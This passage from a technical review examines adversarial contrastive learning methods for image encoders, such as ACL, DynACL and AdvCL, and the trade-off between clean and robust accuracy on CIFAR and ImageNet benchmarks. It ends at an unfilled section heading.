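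Having the two encoders is not equivalent to having one that is both accurate and robust. A system that used the clean settings only for clean images would have to detect which images an attacker had altered, and attacks against the clean settings would almost always succeed.

Training the linear probe on attacked images does not make a cleanly trained encoder robust. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, clean accuracy fell 8.4 points, from 91.02% to 82.63%, while robust accuracy rose only from 0.20% to 0.28%. A linear layer cannot restore the correct class once an attack has moved the representation far enough.

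### After adversarial fine-tuning with labels

ACL looks worse than SimCLR on clean images when the encoders are frozen, but better when both are fully fine-tuned with adversarial training. Jiang and colleagues compared several starting points for this fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, using the TRADES loss for training and PGD attacks for testing.

| Starting point | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
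|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Adversarial-to-adversarial | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| Adversarial-to-standard | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| Dual stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |
| Dual stream, one set of normalisation settings | 73.15 | 40.10 |

Fine-tuning for robustness has already lowered the clean accuracy of every classifier in the table to about ten points or more below the 92.82% that Kim and colleagues obtained with ordinary supervised training. Without repeated runs, the dual stream's 0.6-point lead over SimCLR is weak evidence that robust pre-training improves clean accuracy, but decent evidence that robust pre-training doesn't greatly reduce it.

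The variant that compares only attacked views lost 2.9 points of clean accuracy against SimCLR and gained almost no robustness. It also did worse on clean images than random initial weights. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to enforcing worst-case consistency too aggressively. Adding a loss term for clean views raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and robustness by 2.7. Tran and colleagues later saw the same pattern when they added a clean contrastive loss to adversarial training.

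Separate normalisation made an even larger difference. With a single set of normalisation settings, dual-stream pre-training made the network 6.8 points less accurate on clean images and 9.3 points less robust than training from random weights. Much of the apparent trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in that encoder came from a mismatch between the statistics of clean and adversarial images.

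When training kept the clean and adversarial settings separate, the choice of which set to start fine-tuning from made little difference. Starting from the clean settings gave 82.46% clean and 52.36% robust accuracy, compared with 82.19% and 52.82% for the adversarial settings. Before fine-tuning, the two sets had differed by 30 points in robust accuracy, which supports Fan and colleagues' preference for the linear probe.

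Pre-training also helped on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose from 49.12% with random weights to 56.77% with ACL, and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33%. On a much wider network trained on CIFAR-10, the gains shrank to 0.8 and 1.3 points. Neither comparison includes SimCLR, so the benefit could come from contrastive pre-training in general rather than from its adversarial part.

The same limitation applies to an otherwise impressive result with few labels. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 1% of the images and used the pre-trained network to predict the rest. ACL reached 75.66% clean and 50.67% robust accuracy, compared with 41.88% and 30.46% for an earlier method without pre-training, and 53.54% and 37.75% for pre-training on a task that involves filling in missing image patches. ACL probably did better because its predicted labels were right for 86.73%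 of the training images, against less than half with either alternative. When labels are scarce, a robust encoder's advantage in learning from unlabelled images can easily outweigh a few points of clean accuracy lost to robustness.

### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Jiang and colleagues suggested that dual-stream pre-training might be preferable even for ordinary classifiers. Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) pursued this benefit directly in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*. Their method, CLAE, uses adversarial examples as an extra form of augmentation, and they state that its goal is to learn a better representation rather than to resist attacks.

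CLAE treats each image in a batch as a separate class. The representation of one view of each image acts as the template for its class, and the encoder must match another view to the right template. The attack uses a single gradient step of size $\epsilon$ to perturb all the images from which the templates are computed. Every template enters the loss of every image in the batch, so a perturbation can make an image both harder to match with itself and easier to confuse with others. Training adds the loss on these attacked templates to the ordinary contrastive loss and, as in ACL, uses separate normalisation settings for attacked images.

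The table gives the percentage accuracy of a linear classifier on clean images for an 18-layer encoder. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | SimCLR | CLAE, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | CLAE, $\epsilon = 0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.27 ± 0.17 | 83.32 ± 0.26 | 83.13 ± 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.79 ± 0.21 | 55.52 ± 0.30 | 54.96 ± 0.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.11 ± 0.34 | 41.62 ± 0.20 | 41.46 ± 0.22 |

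On CIFAR-10, the difference was well within the margin of error. On the other two datasets, the smaller perturbation raised clean accuracy by 1.7 and 1.5 points, several times the stated margins. On ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of larger photographs, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 62.4%. When Ho and Vasconcelos tested the encoder trained on ImageNet100 on eight other datasets, CLAE scored higher on seven and tied on the eighth, though some differences were small.

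The SimCLR baseline on CIFAR-10 was eight points less accurate than the one in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and a weakly trained encoder is easier to improve. On CIFAR-100, CLAE kept its lead as Ho and Vasconcelos lengthened the training, and it did better after 400 passes than SimCLR did after 500, so the gain did not come only from faster training. Replacing the single gradient step with PGD, a stronger attack, gave a slightly smaller improvement, so harder perturbations were not always better for clean accuracy.

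These results show that training on small worst-case perturbations doesn't always make a contrastive encoder less accurate. They leave open whether an encoder can become robust without losing accuracy. Ho and Vasconcelos did not aim for robustness, and their training may have produced little of it. This happened in ACL's clean settings, where adversarial training with separate normalisation preserved clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed close to zero.

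Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, turned the usual attack around. A normal adversarial example looks almost the same as the original and raises the loss. Theirs should differ as much as possible from the original without raising the loss. For an image $x$ they look for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; I(x,\, x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(x+\delta)\le \ell(x),$$

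where $I$ is an estimate of mutual information and $\ell$ is the model's training loss. A single image has no distribution from which to compute mutual information, so they use the outputs of the network's first convolutional layer as a stand-in sample. The resulting measure is better understood as a score of visual similarity than as information in the strict sense.

Hsu and colleagues generated such examples from the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained SimCLR on the enlarged dataset. Clean accuracy rose by 1.58 points from 91.30%, a baseline almost identical to that of Kim and colleagues. When Hsu and colleagues implemented CLAE themselves, it slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. This conflicts less with Ho and Vasconcelos than it seems, because the original gain of 0.05 points was indistinguishable from zero, and Hsu and colleagues do not report testing CLAE on the datasets where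 it had helped.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the improvement to examples that stay close to the range of natural images, whereas ordinary attacks may leave that range and harm accuracy. The SimCLR experiment does not test this explanation, because it compares the retrained encoder with the original and with CLAE, but not with an encoder that received the same number of additional images altered by plain noise. Hsu and colleagues made that comparison for autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their inputs, and found that noise sometimes helped almost as much as their examples.

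The retrained encoder was also harder to attack than ordinary SimCLR. At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, more than 40% of attacks on correctly classified images failed. Clean accuracy and robustness therefore rose together, which fits the theoretical result that the two may conflict only above a certain budget. The benefit was mostly at budgets of 0.02 or less, well below the usual 8/255. The test may also overstate the benefit, because each PGD step was 0.01. That equals the entire budget in the 40% result, and steps that large can miss perturbations that smaller steps would find.

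## Experiments that vary the strength and kind of augmentation

Besides adversarial examples, researchers have varied the crops and colour changes that an encoder learns to ignore. In ordinary contrastive training, stronger augmentation raises clean accuracy up to a point, then stops helping or does harm. That point depends on what the later task needs and on how strictly the loss makes views match. In adversarial contrastive training, strong augmentation also makes the encoder less robust, so clean and robust accuracy peak at different settings.

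### How much distortion an ordinary encoder tolerates

Chen and colleagues tested SimCLR on ImageNet with augmentations applied singly and in pairs. No single augmentation was enough, and random cropping combined with colour distortion worked best. Raising the colour distortion from an eighth of full strength to full strength increased the accuracy of a linear probe from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive training needs the distortion to stop the encoder from matching views by colour alone, while in supervised training the labels already specify which images belong together.

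Wang and Qi (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Stronger Augmentations*, used much stronger augmentations than SimCLR. Their method picks one of 14 operations at random, such as shearing, rotating by up to 30 degrees or inverting the colours, and applies it with probability 0.5. It repeats this five times, so an image undergoes 2.5 operations on average. They tested it in MoCo v2, where one encoder processes one view of an image, the query, and a slowly updated copy of that encoder processes another view, the key. The negatives are 65,536 stored keys from earlier batches.

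| Training on ImageNet for 200 epochs | Linear accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| MoCo v2 with its usual augmentations | 67.5 |
| Strong augmentation of the query | 67.7 |
| Strong augmentation of query and key | 67.0 |
| Usual pair plus a strongly augmented view, contrastive loss | 68.0 |
| Usual pair plus a strongly augmented view, softer loss (CLSA) | 69.4 |

Simply replacing the usual views with strongly augmented ones made almost no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Wang and Qi attribute this to the loss, which requires a badly distorted image to have the same representation as a mildly distorted one. Their method, CLSA, asks for less. Let $z'$ be the representation of the mildly augmented query and $z''$ that of the strongly augmented one. Each is compared with the key of the same image and with the stored keys, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities $p(z_j|z')$ and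 $p(z_j|z'')$. The added loss is

$$L_D = -\sum_j p(z_j|z')\,\log p(z_j|z'').$$

Suppose the mild view of a cat gives probability 0.6 to its own key, 0.3 to the key of another cat and 0.1 to that of a car. The contrastive loss would push the strong view towards probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. CLSA's loss is lowest when the strong view gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it doesn't push the strong view to match its own key better than the mild view does. It also trains the model to treat the other cat as a closer match than the car.

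The last two rows of the table compare these losses on the same kinds of views. The softer loss accounts for 1.4 points of the 1.9-point gain over MoCo v2, and the remaining 0.5 points came from adding a strong view to the usual pair. The extra view also takes time to process. When each method trained for about 53 hours, CLSA reached 68.3%, only 0.8 points ahead of MoCo v2.

Wang and Qi also changed how many times CLSA applies a random operation. They measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images. Accuracy rose from 51.9% with no operations to 52.8% with 3 and 53.0% with 5, then fell to 52.6% with 7. This matches the pattern that Zhang, Wang and Wang found for crop size, but the differences between 3, 5 and 7 operations are small enough to be noise.

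### Tasks that need what the augmentation removes

These experiments measured accuracy on ImageNet classes, most of which do not depend on an object's exact colour or orientation. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2021), Xiao and colleagues point out that an encoder trained to ignore colour can do badly at telling red cars from yellow ones. To address this, they give one network several output spaces, each invariant to all the augmentations except one, so the space that is not trained to ignore colour retains it.

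Ericsson and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, also from 2021. They found that contrastive encoders become invariant to the augmentations used in training, and that much of this invariance carries over to real changes in pose and lighting. Some downstream tasks benefited from an invariance that harmed others, so the standard augmentations lowered accuracy on part of the set they tested. Combining encoders with different invariances worked well across all of their tasks. As the shape-and-colour argument predicts, the effect of an invariance depends on the task, so the loss of clean accuracy on one task cannot be used to estimate the loss on another.

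Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020), in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, measured how much information about an augmentation remains in an encoder's representation. They distorted the colours of CIFAR-10 images and trained a linear model to predict the distortion settings from the representation. For ordinary SimCLR, the squared error was 0.0353, compared with 0.0408 for always predicting the average, so the model explained about 13% of the variation. With an encoder trained to be more strongly invariant, the linear model did no better than predicting the average. A more complex model might still have recovered some information about the distortion.

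The same paper introduces Spirograph, an artificial dataset for which the features the encoder should keep are known exactly. Each image shows a looping curve like those drawn with toothed toy wheels. Ten numbers determine the curve's shape, its sharpness and the colours. Foster and colleagues treated six as augmentations and used the other four as prediction tasks. Stronger invariance to the six reduced the error on every task, by 25% for one shape parameter, 35% for another, 42% for sharpness and 88% for the amount of red in the curve.

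The amount of green in the curve was one of the six features that a linear model could not recover from the more invariant encoder. The method that reduced the error for red by 88% would therefore have failed at predicting green. The gains depend on the experimenter sorting the features correctly beforehand, which is easy in a dataset built for the purpose and harder with photographs.

### Training for more invariance

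SimCLR makes an encoder only partly invariant to its augmentations, and several methods push it further while leaving the augmentations unchanged. Foster and colleagues penalise the encoder for responding to small changes in the colour distortion. Let $\alpha$ stand for the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue settings, and let $F(\alpha)$ be the component of the normalised representation along a random direction. Their penalty for an image is

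$$\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[\nabla_\alpha F(\alpha)\cdot(\alpha'_j-\alpha)\big]^2,$$

where $\alpha'_1,\dots,\alpha'_L$ are other random settings and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The gradient gives the rate at which $F$ changes with each setting. If $F$ changes by 0.5 per unit of brightness and another setting is 0.2 units brighter, the estimated change is 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum. One gradient serves for all $L = 100$ alternative settings, so the encoder does not have to process 100 extra images. The penalty covers only colour, because a flip has no gradient and they did not apply it to crops.

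Lee, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *Compressive Visual Representations*, instead limit the information that an encoder keeps about one view alone. If $X$ and $Y$ are two views of an image and $Z$ is the representation of $X$, their method, C-SimCLR, minimises

$$\beta\, I(X;Z\,|\,Y) - I(Y;Z).$$

The second term rewards information about the other view, as InfoNCE does. The first penalises whatever $Z$ reveals about $X$ that $Y$ does not, such as the exact position of the crop. The method estimates this penalty by adding random noise to the representation during training, then comparing the noisy representation's probability given its own view with its probability given the other view. A large difference means the representation contains details specific to its own view.

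ArCL aligns the two farthest views of each image, which Zhao and colleagues pick from a small random sample. The farthest pair among four or eight random views is still far from the true worst case. In their theory, the bound on this gap shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/d}$, where $m$ is the number of views and $d$ is the number of adjustable augmentation settings. With four settings, halving this term would take 16 times as many views.

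All three methods raised clean accuracy in most tests. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on frozen encoders. The ArCL results use the best number of views in each CIFAR comparison and four views in the ImageNet comparisons.

| Method and starting point | Pre-training data | Test data | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, MoCo v2, 18 layers | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 52.3 | 54.1 |
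| Gradient penalty, MoCo v2, 50 layers | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 58.9 |
| C-SimCLR, 50 layers | ImageNet | ImageNet | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| ArCL, SimCLR, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 88.81 | 90.84 |
| ArCL, SimCLR, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 53.12 | 55.96 |
| ArCL, MoCo v2, 50 layers | ImageNet | ImageNet | 70.64 | 69.80 |
| ArCL, MoCo v2, 50 layers | ImageNet | Average of nine other datasets | 72.21 | 74.35 |

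The gains from the gradient penalty and C-SimCLR are several times the reported variation between runs, but how much of each gain comes from invariance is less clear. Zhao and colleagues ran the best control, in which they trained an encoder on the same number of views as ArCL but averaged the similarity over all pairs. This encoder did about as well as the ordinary method, so ArCL's advantage comes from concentrating on the worst pair, not from seeing more augmented images.

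For C-SimCLR, much of the gain seems to come from the added noise. In runs of 300 epochs, ordinary SimCLR reached 69.0% accuracy. Adding noise without explicit compression ($\beta = 0$) raised this to 69.7%, and the best setting, $\beta = 1$, gave 70.2%, so the compression term contributed about 0.5 of the 1.2 points. At $\beta = 1.5$ accuracy fell back to 69.7%, and at $\beta = 2$ training could collapse. Foster and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Spirograph, where errors fell as they strengthened the penalty and then rose again.

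Averaging over augmented copies at test time helped even more. Foster and colleagues encoded 40 augmented copies of each image and gave the classifier the average representation. On CIFAR-100 this raised the accuracy of the 18-layer encoder with the gradient penalty from 54.1% to 60.6%, and that of the 50-layer encoder from 58.9% to 64.4%. The average varies much less with the random crop and colour than the representation of a single copy does, but it also combines information from 40 views of the image. On CIFAR-10, averaging the classifier's predictions for the separate copies gave similar accuracy, so the benefit may have little to do with the invariance of the representation.

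ArCL's results on ImageNet come closest to showing a loss on one task and a gain on others. When Zhao and colleagues trained an 800-epoch MoCo encoder for 50 more epochs, ArCL lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 points and raised the average on nine smaller datasets by 2.1, with gains of more than three points on aircraft, cars and flowers. ImageNet accuracy did not fall in every setting. After 100 extra epochs, ArCL was slightly above the baseline with three views and 1.2 points below it with four. When trained from scratch for 200 epochs, ArCL with four views gained 1.2 points.

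They report still larger gains after fine-tuning the whole network on each small dataset, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 rising from 72.58% for the MoCo baseline to 81.17%. The baseline figure is suspicious because fine-tuning normally improves on a linear probe, and the same encoder reached 75.14% with a probe. Part of the gain may therefore reflect fine-tuning settings that did not suit the baseline.

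More invariant encoders were also more accurate when images changed in ordinary ways. On ImageNet-C, which adds synthetic corruptions to ImageNet photographs, C-SimCLR's accuracy was 36.8% and SimCLR's was 35.0%. On ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, C-SimCLR's accuracy was 20.8% and SimCLR's was 18.7%. The encoders of Foster and colleagues lost less accuracy when the test images had stronger colour distortion than the training images.

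None of these tests involved an attacker. Lee and colleagues argue that compression should make an encoder smoother, and smoothness is closely related to adversarial robustness. But their training reduces a lower bound on how fast the representation can change, which does not limit the maximum rate of change, and they say that their argument is not a proof. Foster and colleagues also distinguish the robustness they aim for from adversarial robustness.

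### Strong augmentation under adversarial training

Luo and colleagues studied what happens when an encoder has to learn both kinds of invariance at once. They trained ACL, Jiang and colleagues' dual-stream method, with augmentation strength $s$ varying from 0 to 1. All settings include random horizontal flips.

| Strength $s$ | Smallest crop (share of image area) | Largest change in brightness, contrast or saturation | Chance of a colour change | Chance of conversion to grey |
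|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 (usual for contrastive training) | 10% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

On CIFAR-10, lowering the augmentation strength $s$ from 1 to 0.5 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 41.79% but reduced clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues judged $s = 0.5$ to be roughly the best compromise, though its robust accuracy was still well below the 46.23% achieved by supervised adversarial training. Weakening the augmentation further did not close the gap, because the encoder then learned poorer representations.

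They give two reasons why strong augmentation makes the encoder less robust. The first is that the training images no longer resemble the test images. They measured this difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of images have the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge. The discrepancy between the augmented CIFAR-10 training images and the unaltered test images was about six times as large with the usual contrastive augmentations as with the mild shifts and flips of supervised adversarial training. An encoder may therefore learn to resist attacks on small, oddly coloured crops without learning to resist them equally well on whole photographs.

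The other reason is that the classes stop being separate. Without strong augmentation, CIFAR-10 images of different classes are too far apart for attacks of 8/255 to make two of them identical. When Luo and colleagues augmented every training image 50 times with the contrastive augmentations, the smallest distance between classes fell close to zero. Some photographs contain completely black or white areas, and a small crop of such an area looks the same whether the photograph shows a bird or a cat, so no encoder can tell these views apart, even without an attack.

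A minimum is a weak measure of how often this happens, because it is zero whether two crops among millions are blank or a tenth of them are. The sixfold difference between training and test images is better evidence because it describes the whole dataset, but it compares raw pixel values, and a shift in those need not matter to a network. Luo and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated both measurements with features from a trained network. They also proved that a larger gap between training and test data loosens an upper bound on test error, which is compatible with their explanation but does not show that the error must rise.

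Strong augmentation also harmed supervised adversarial training in the same experiments, so the damage does not depend on the contrastive loss. Unlike supervised training, however, contrastive training needs strong augmentation. According to augmentation-overlap theory, the encoder can group different images of a class only if their augmented views sometimes look alike. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off for the size of image patches.

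### Weakening the augmentation during training

If the encoder needs strong augmentation to learn and weak augmentation to become robust on ordinary images, it could receive one after the other. This is the idea behind DynACL, the method that Luo and colleagues propose. At epoch $t$ the strength is

$$s(t) = 1 - \Big\lfloor \frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor \frac{K}{T},$$

where $T$ is the length of training and $K$ the number of epochs between changes. With $T = 1000$ and $K = 50$, the strength starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs, reaching 0.05 in the last stage.

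DynACL also replaces ACL's equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses with $1-w$ and $1+w$, where $w = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-s)$. The weights are equal at the start of training, 0.67 and 1.33 halfway through, and 0.37 and 1.63 in the last stage. By then, the adversarial loss has more than four times the weight of the clean loss.

A further version, DynACL++, adds a short training stage that uses no true labels. It clusters the training images by the representations that the encoder produces with its clean normalisation settings, and treats each cluster as a class. It then trains a linear layer to predict these classes from the representations produced with the adversarial normalisation settings, and finally trains the whole network for 25 epochs with TRADES.

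The table shows how each part changed the results on CIFAR-10, using a linear probe trained on clean images and AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Gradual weakening of augmentation, with reweighting | Training on clusters | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (ACL) | No | 79.32 | 37.62 |
| No | Yes | 77.40 | 43.24 |
| Yes (DynACL) | No | 77.41 | 45.04 |
| Yes (DynACL++) | Yes | 79.81 | 46.46 |

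DynACL gained 7.4 points of robust accuracy over ACL and lost 1.9 points of clean accuracy. It also uses a momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network like the one in MoCo, which recovered some of the clean accuracy lost to the new schedule and loss weights but hardly affected robustness. When Luo and colleagues applied only the schedule and weights to ACL, they measured 75.76% clean and 44.92% robust accuracy. These two changes therefore lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points and account for nearly all of the gain in robustness.

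The cluster stage accounts for the rest of the difference. Without DynACL, it lowered ACL's clean accuracy by 1.9 points, but after DynACL it raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The resulting encoder is nearly nine points more robust than ACL and half a point more accurate on clean images, so ACL's trade-off was not the best available. The gain in clean accuracy is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

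Weakening the augmentation accounts for only part of the improvement. When Luo and colleagues kept the augmentation schedule in DynACL++ but gave both losses equal weight throughout training, clean accuracy was 77.83% and robust accuracy 44.81%. The schedule thus added about 1.6 points of robust accuracy over ACL plus the cluster stage. Changing the weights during training added another 1.7 points of robust accuracy and two points of clean accuracy. More weight on attacked images late in training therefore improved both measures, which would not be expected from a simple trade-off between the two losses.

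Changing the details of the schedule had little effect. Values of $K$ between 1 and 100 gave robust accuracies from 45.77% to 46.46%. Stopping the decline at $s = 0.3$ gave 80.14% clean and 45.89% robust accuracy, so reducing $s$ further lowered clean accuracy by about a third of a point and raised robust accuracy by just over half a point.

The next table compares the methods on three datasets, again listing clean accuracy before robust accuracy. STL-10 has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones.

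| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35 / 46.23 | 58.98 / 23.27 | 49.38 / 29.21 |
| RoCL | 77.90 / 26.12 | 42.93 / 8.72 | 78.19 / 26.51 |
| ACL | 79.32 / 37.62 | 45.34 / 15.68 | 71.21 / 33.24 |
| AdvCL without outside data | 73.23 / 37.46 | 37.58 / 15.45 | 72.11 / 45.26 |
| AdvCL with ImageNet | 80.85 / 42.57 | 48.34 / 19.78 | – |
| DynACL | 77.41 / 45.04 | 45.73 / 19.25 | 69.67 / 46.59 |
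| DynACL++ | 79.81 / 46.46 | 52.26 / 20.05 | 70.93 / 47.21 |

Luo and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as the first time an adversarial method without labels surpassed its supervised counterpart. This is true of robust accuracy, where DynACL++ leads by 0.2 points, but it is 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 it trails on both measures. On STL-10 it is far ahead on both, as one would expect when supervised training has so few labels. There is also a trade-off among the contrastive methods on STL-10, where RoCL has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy.

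The comparison depends on how well Luo and colleagues reproduced the older methods. Their ACL encoder matches the clean accuracy that Jiang and colleagues reported with the same kind of probe, and its robust accuracy under PGD is 40.44%, ten points above the original 30.31%. A weak reproduction of ACL therefore does not explain DynACL's lead, but the size of that lead is still based on one team's measurements of both methods.

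The results also depend on the evaluation method. After adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, DynACL reached 81.84% clean and 50.54% robust accuracy, compared with 82.11% and 49.46% for ACL. This reduced DynACL's lead in robust accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.1. With a linear probe trained on attacked images, DynACL's clean accuracy dropped to 72.87% while its robust accuracy rose by less than a point. DynACL++ maintained a clean accuracy of 78.84% with the same kind of probe.

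These tables include no ordinary encoder, but Luo and colleagues trained one on the CIFAR images alone so that they could run AdvCL without ImageNet. It reached 88.15% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.78% on CIFAR-100. DynACL++'s clean accuracy is 8.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. These gaps give only a rough estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness, because Luo and colleagues did not intend the ordinary encoder as a matched control for DynACL++.

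## Training methods designed to reduce the cost, and what their results show

From 2021, researchers designed training methods that each try to remove one suspected cause of the lost accuracy, such as attacks on heavily cropped images or a conflict between the two parts of training. Most of these methods balance clean and robust accuracy better than RoCL or ACL, but none matches an ordinary encoder on clean images while withstanding a convincing attack. On CIFAR-10, the encoders tested under AutoAttack with a linear probe still lose about 5 to 12 points of clean accuracy, depending on the method and the ordinary encoder used as the baseline.

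### Attacking whole images

RoCL and ACL perturb randomly cropped and recoloured views, but a test-time attacker perturbs whole photographs. Fan and colleagues designed AdvCL to remove this mismatch. It keeps two ordinary augmented views, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, and creates a third by adding the attack to the unaugmented image $x$. It makes a fourth view, $x_h$, by applying a Fourier transform to $x$, deleting the low frequencies and transforming the result back, which leaves mostly edges and fine texture.

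AdvCL also addresses a second suspected cause. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to tell individual images apart, which may not make it robust at telling classes apart. Fan and colleagues therefore group the training images by the representations of an ordinary encoder, using k-means clustering, and treat each image's cluster $c$ as its label. The full loss for an image is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x),t'(x),x+\delta,x_h\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\phi(f(x+\delta')),c\big),$$

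where $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is the contrastive loss over all pairs of the four views, $\phi$ is a linear classifier on the encoder $f$, and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is its cross-entropy.

Fan and colleagues varied the views while keeping the cluster labels. On CIFAR-10, they trained a linear probe on clean images and measured robustness against a 20-step PGD attack.

| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
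|---|---|---|
| One attacked crop, one clean crop | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Two attacked crops | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Two attacked crops, two clean crops | 74.22 | 43.51 |
| Attacked whole image, two clean crops | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same, with the high-frequency view | 80.85 | 50.45 |

Attacking the whole image raised clean accuracy by at least three points and robust accuracy by almost seven. The number of views does not explain the gain, because training with four views and attacked crops did much worse. This supports Luo and colleagues' later finding that strong augmentation interferes with robustness. The high-frequency view, which features prominently in the paper, added less than a point to either measure.

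The cluster labels had a larger effect. Without them, clean accuracy was 77.73% and robust accuracy was 48.89%. Dividing the images into just two clusters raised these to 79.72% and 50.09%, so the clusters did not need to resemble the real classes. Combining clusterings with five different numbers of clusters gave the best result.

The labels did not have to come from outside data in these tests. Ten clusters from a SimCLR encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 80.34% clean accuracy, slightly more than ten clusters from an ImageNet encoder. Luo and colleagues measured 73.23% when they ran AdvCL without ImageNet, which is lower than Fan and colleagues' result with no cluster labels at all. The drop is therefore probably due at least partly to some difference between the two teams' training runs other than the missing ImageNet data.

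Fan and colleagues say AdvCL improves robustness "without loss of model accuracy", but they compare it only with other robust encoders. The claim fails even in that comparison on CIFAR-100, where AdvCL's clean accuracy was 48.34%, compared with 49.53% for RoCL and 50.53% for a network that they trained adversarially with labels and tested with the same kind of probe.

### Attacked images as weaker positives

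Adversarial contrastive training perturbs an image until its representation resembles that of another image, then trains the model to represent the clean and perturbed versions similarly. Yu, Lou and colleagues argue that this can move the clean image's representation towards that of the other image, a problem they call identity confusion (*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, 2022).

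Their first remedy changes which of the two versions moves. They split the similarity between a clean representation $z$ and an attacked one $z^{\mathrm{adv}}$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z,z^{\mathrm{adv}})=\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z,z^{\mathrm{adv}})+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z^{\mathrm{adv}},z).$$

The bar means that only the first argument receives a gradient. $\alpha$ sets how the gradient is split between the clean and attacked versions, without changing the value of the similarity. At 0.5 the split is equal, while at 0.2 the clean version gets a fifth and the attacked version four-fifths. Yu and colleagues call attacked images treated this way inferior positives. In one variant, $\alpha$ rises towards 0.5 as the distance between the clean and attacked representations shrinks.

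The second remedy treats attacked images as hard negatives. Its loss gives more weight to more similar negative pairs, so it pushes an attacked image harder away from another photograph it has drifted towards. The loss also subtracts an estimate of the contribution from negatives of the same class, because images of the same class should stay close together.

Yu and colleagues tested the first remedy on its own in a simplified model with two clean views and one attacked view. A fixed $\alpha$ raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% and left robust accuracy at 50.2%. Nothing else in the training changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from pulling clean images towards attacked ones. At $\alpha = 1$, where only the clean image moves, all representations collapsed to one point. Yu and colleagues take this as further evidence of identity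 confusion, but the setting is too extreme to reveal much about ordinary training.

They then used the new loss in RoCL and AdvCL. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, both measured with a clean linear probe.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.84 / 38.98 | 55.71 / 18.49 |
| RoCL with inferior positives | 87.63 / 41.46 | 59.30 / 21.34 |
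| RoCL with both remedies | 85.69 / 42.96 | 59.74 / 22.54 |
| AdvCL | 81.35 / 51.00 | 47.98 / 27.99 |
| AdvCL with both remedies | 83.15 / 52.65 | 50.59 / 29.12 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose in every row. However, the two remedies lowered AdvCL's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.45% to 45.72% when the probe was trained on attacked images, so their benefit depends on the evaluation protocol.

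The gain in robustness also depends on the attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) retrained AdvCL with and without the asymmetric loss and tested both encoders on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Adding the loss raised clean accuracy from 80.78% to 83.18%, but robust accuracy only from 42.58% to 42.68%. The method therefore seems useful for recovering clean accuracy, but not for improving robustness against this attack.

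On CIFAR-100, too, a low baseline can easily hide the loss in accuracy. RoCL with both remedies reached 59.74%, which is higher than the 57.46% that Kim and colleagues reported for ordinary SimCLR but six points lower than the 65.78% that Luo and colleagues reached with an ordinary encoder.

### An ordinary encoder as the teacher

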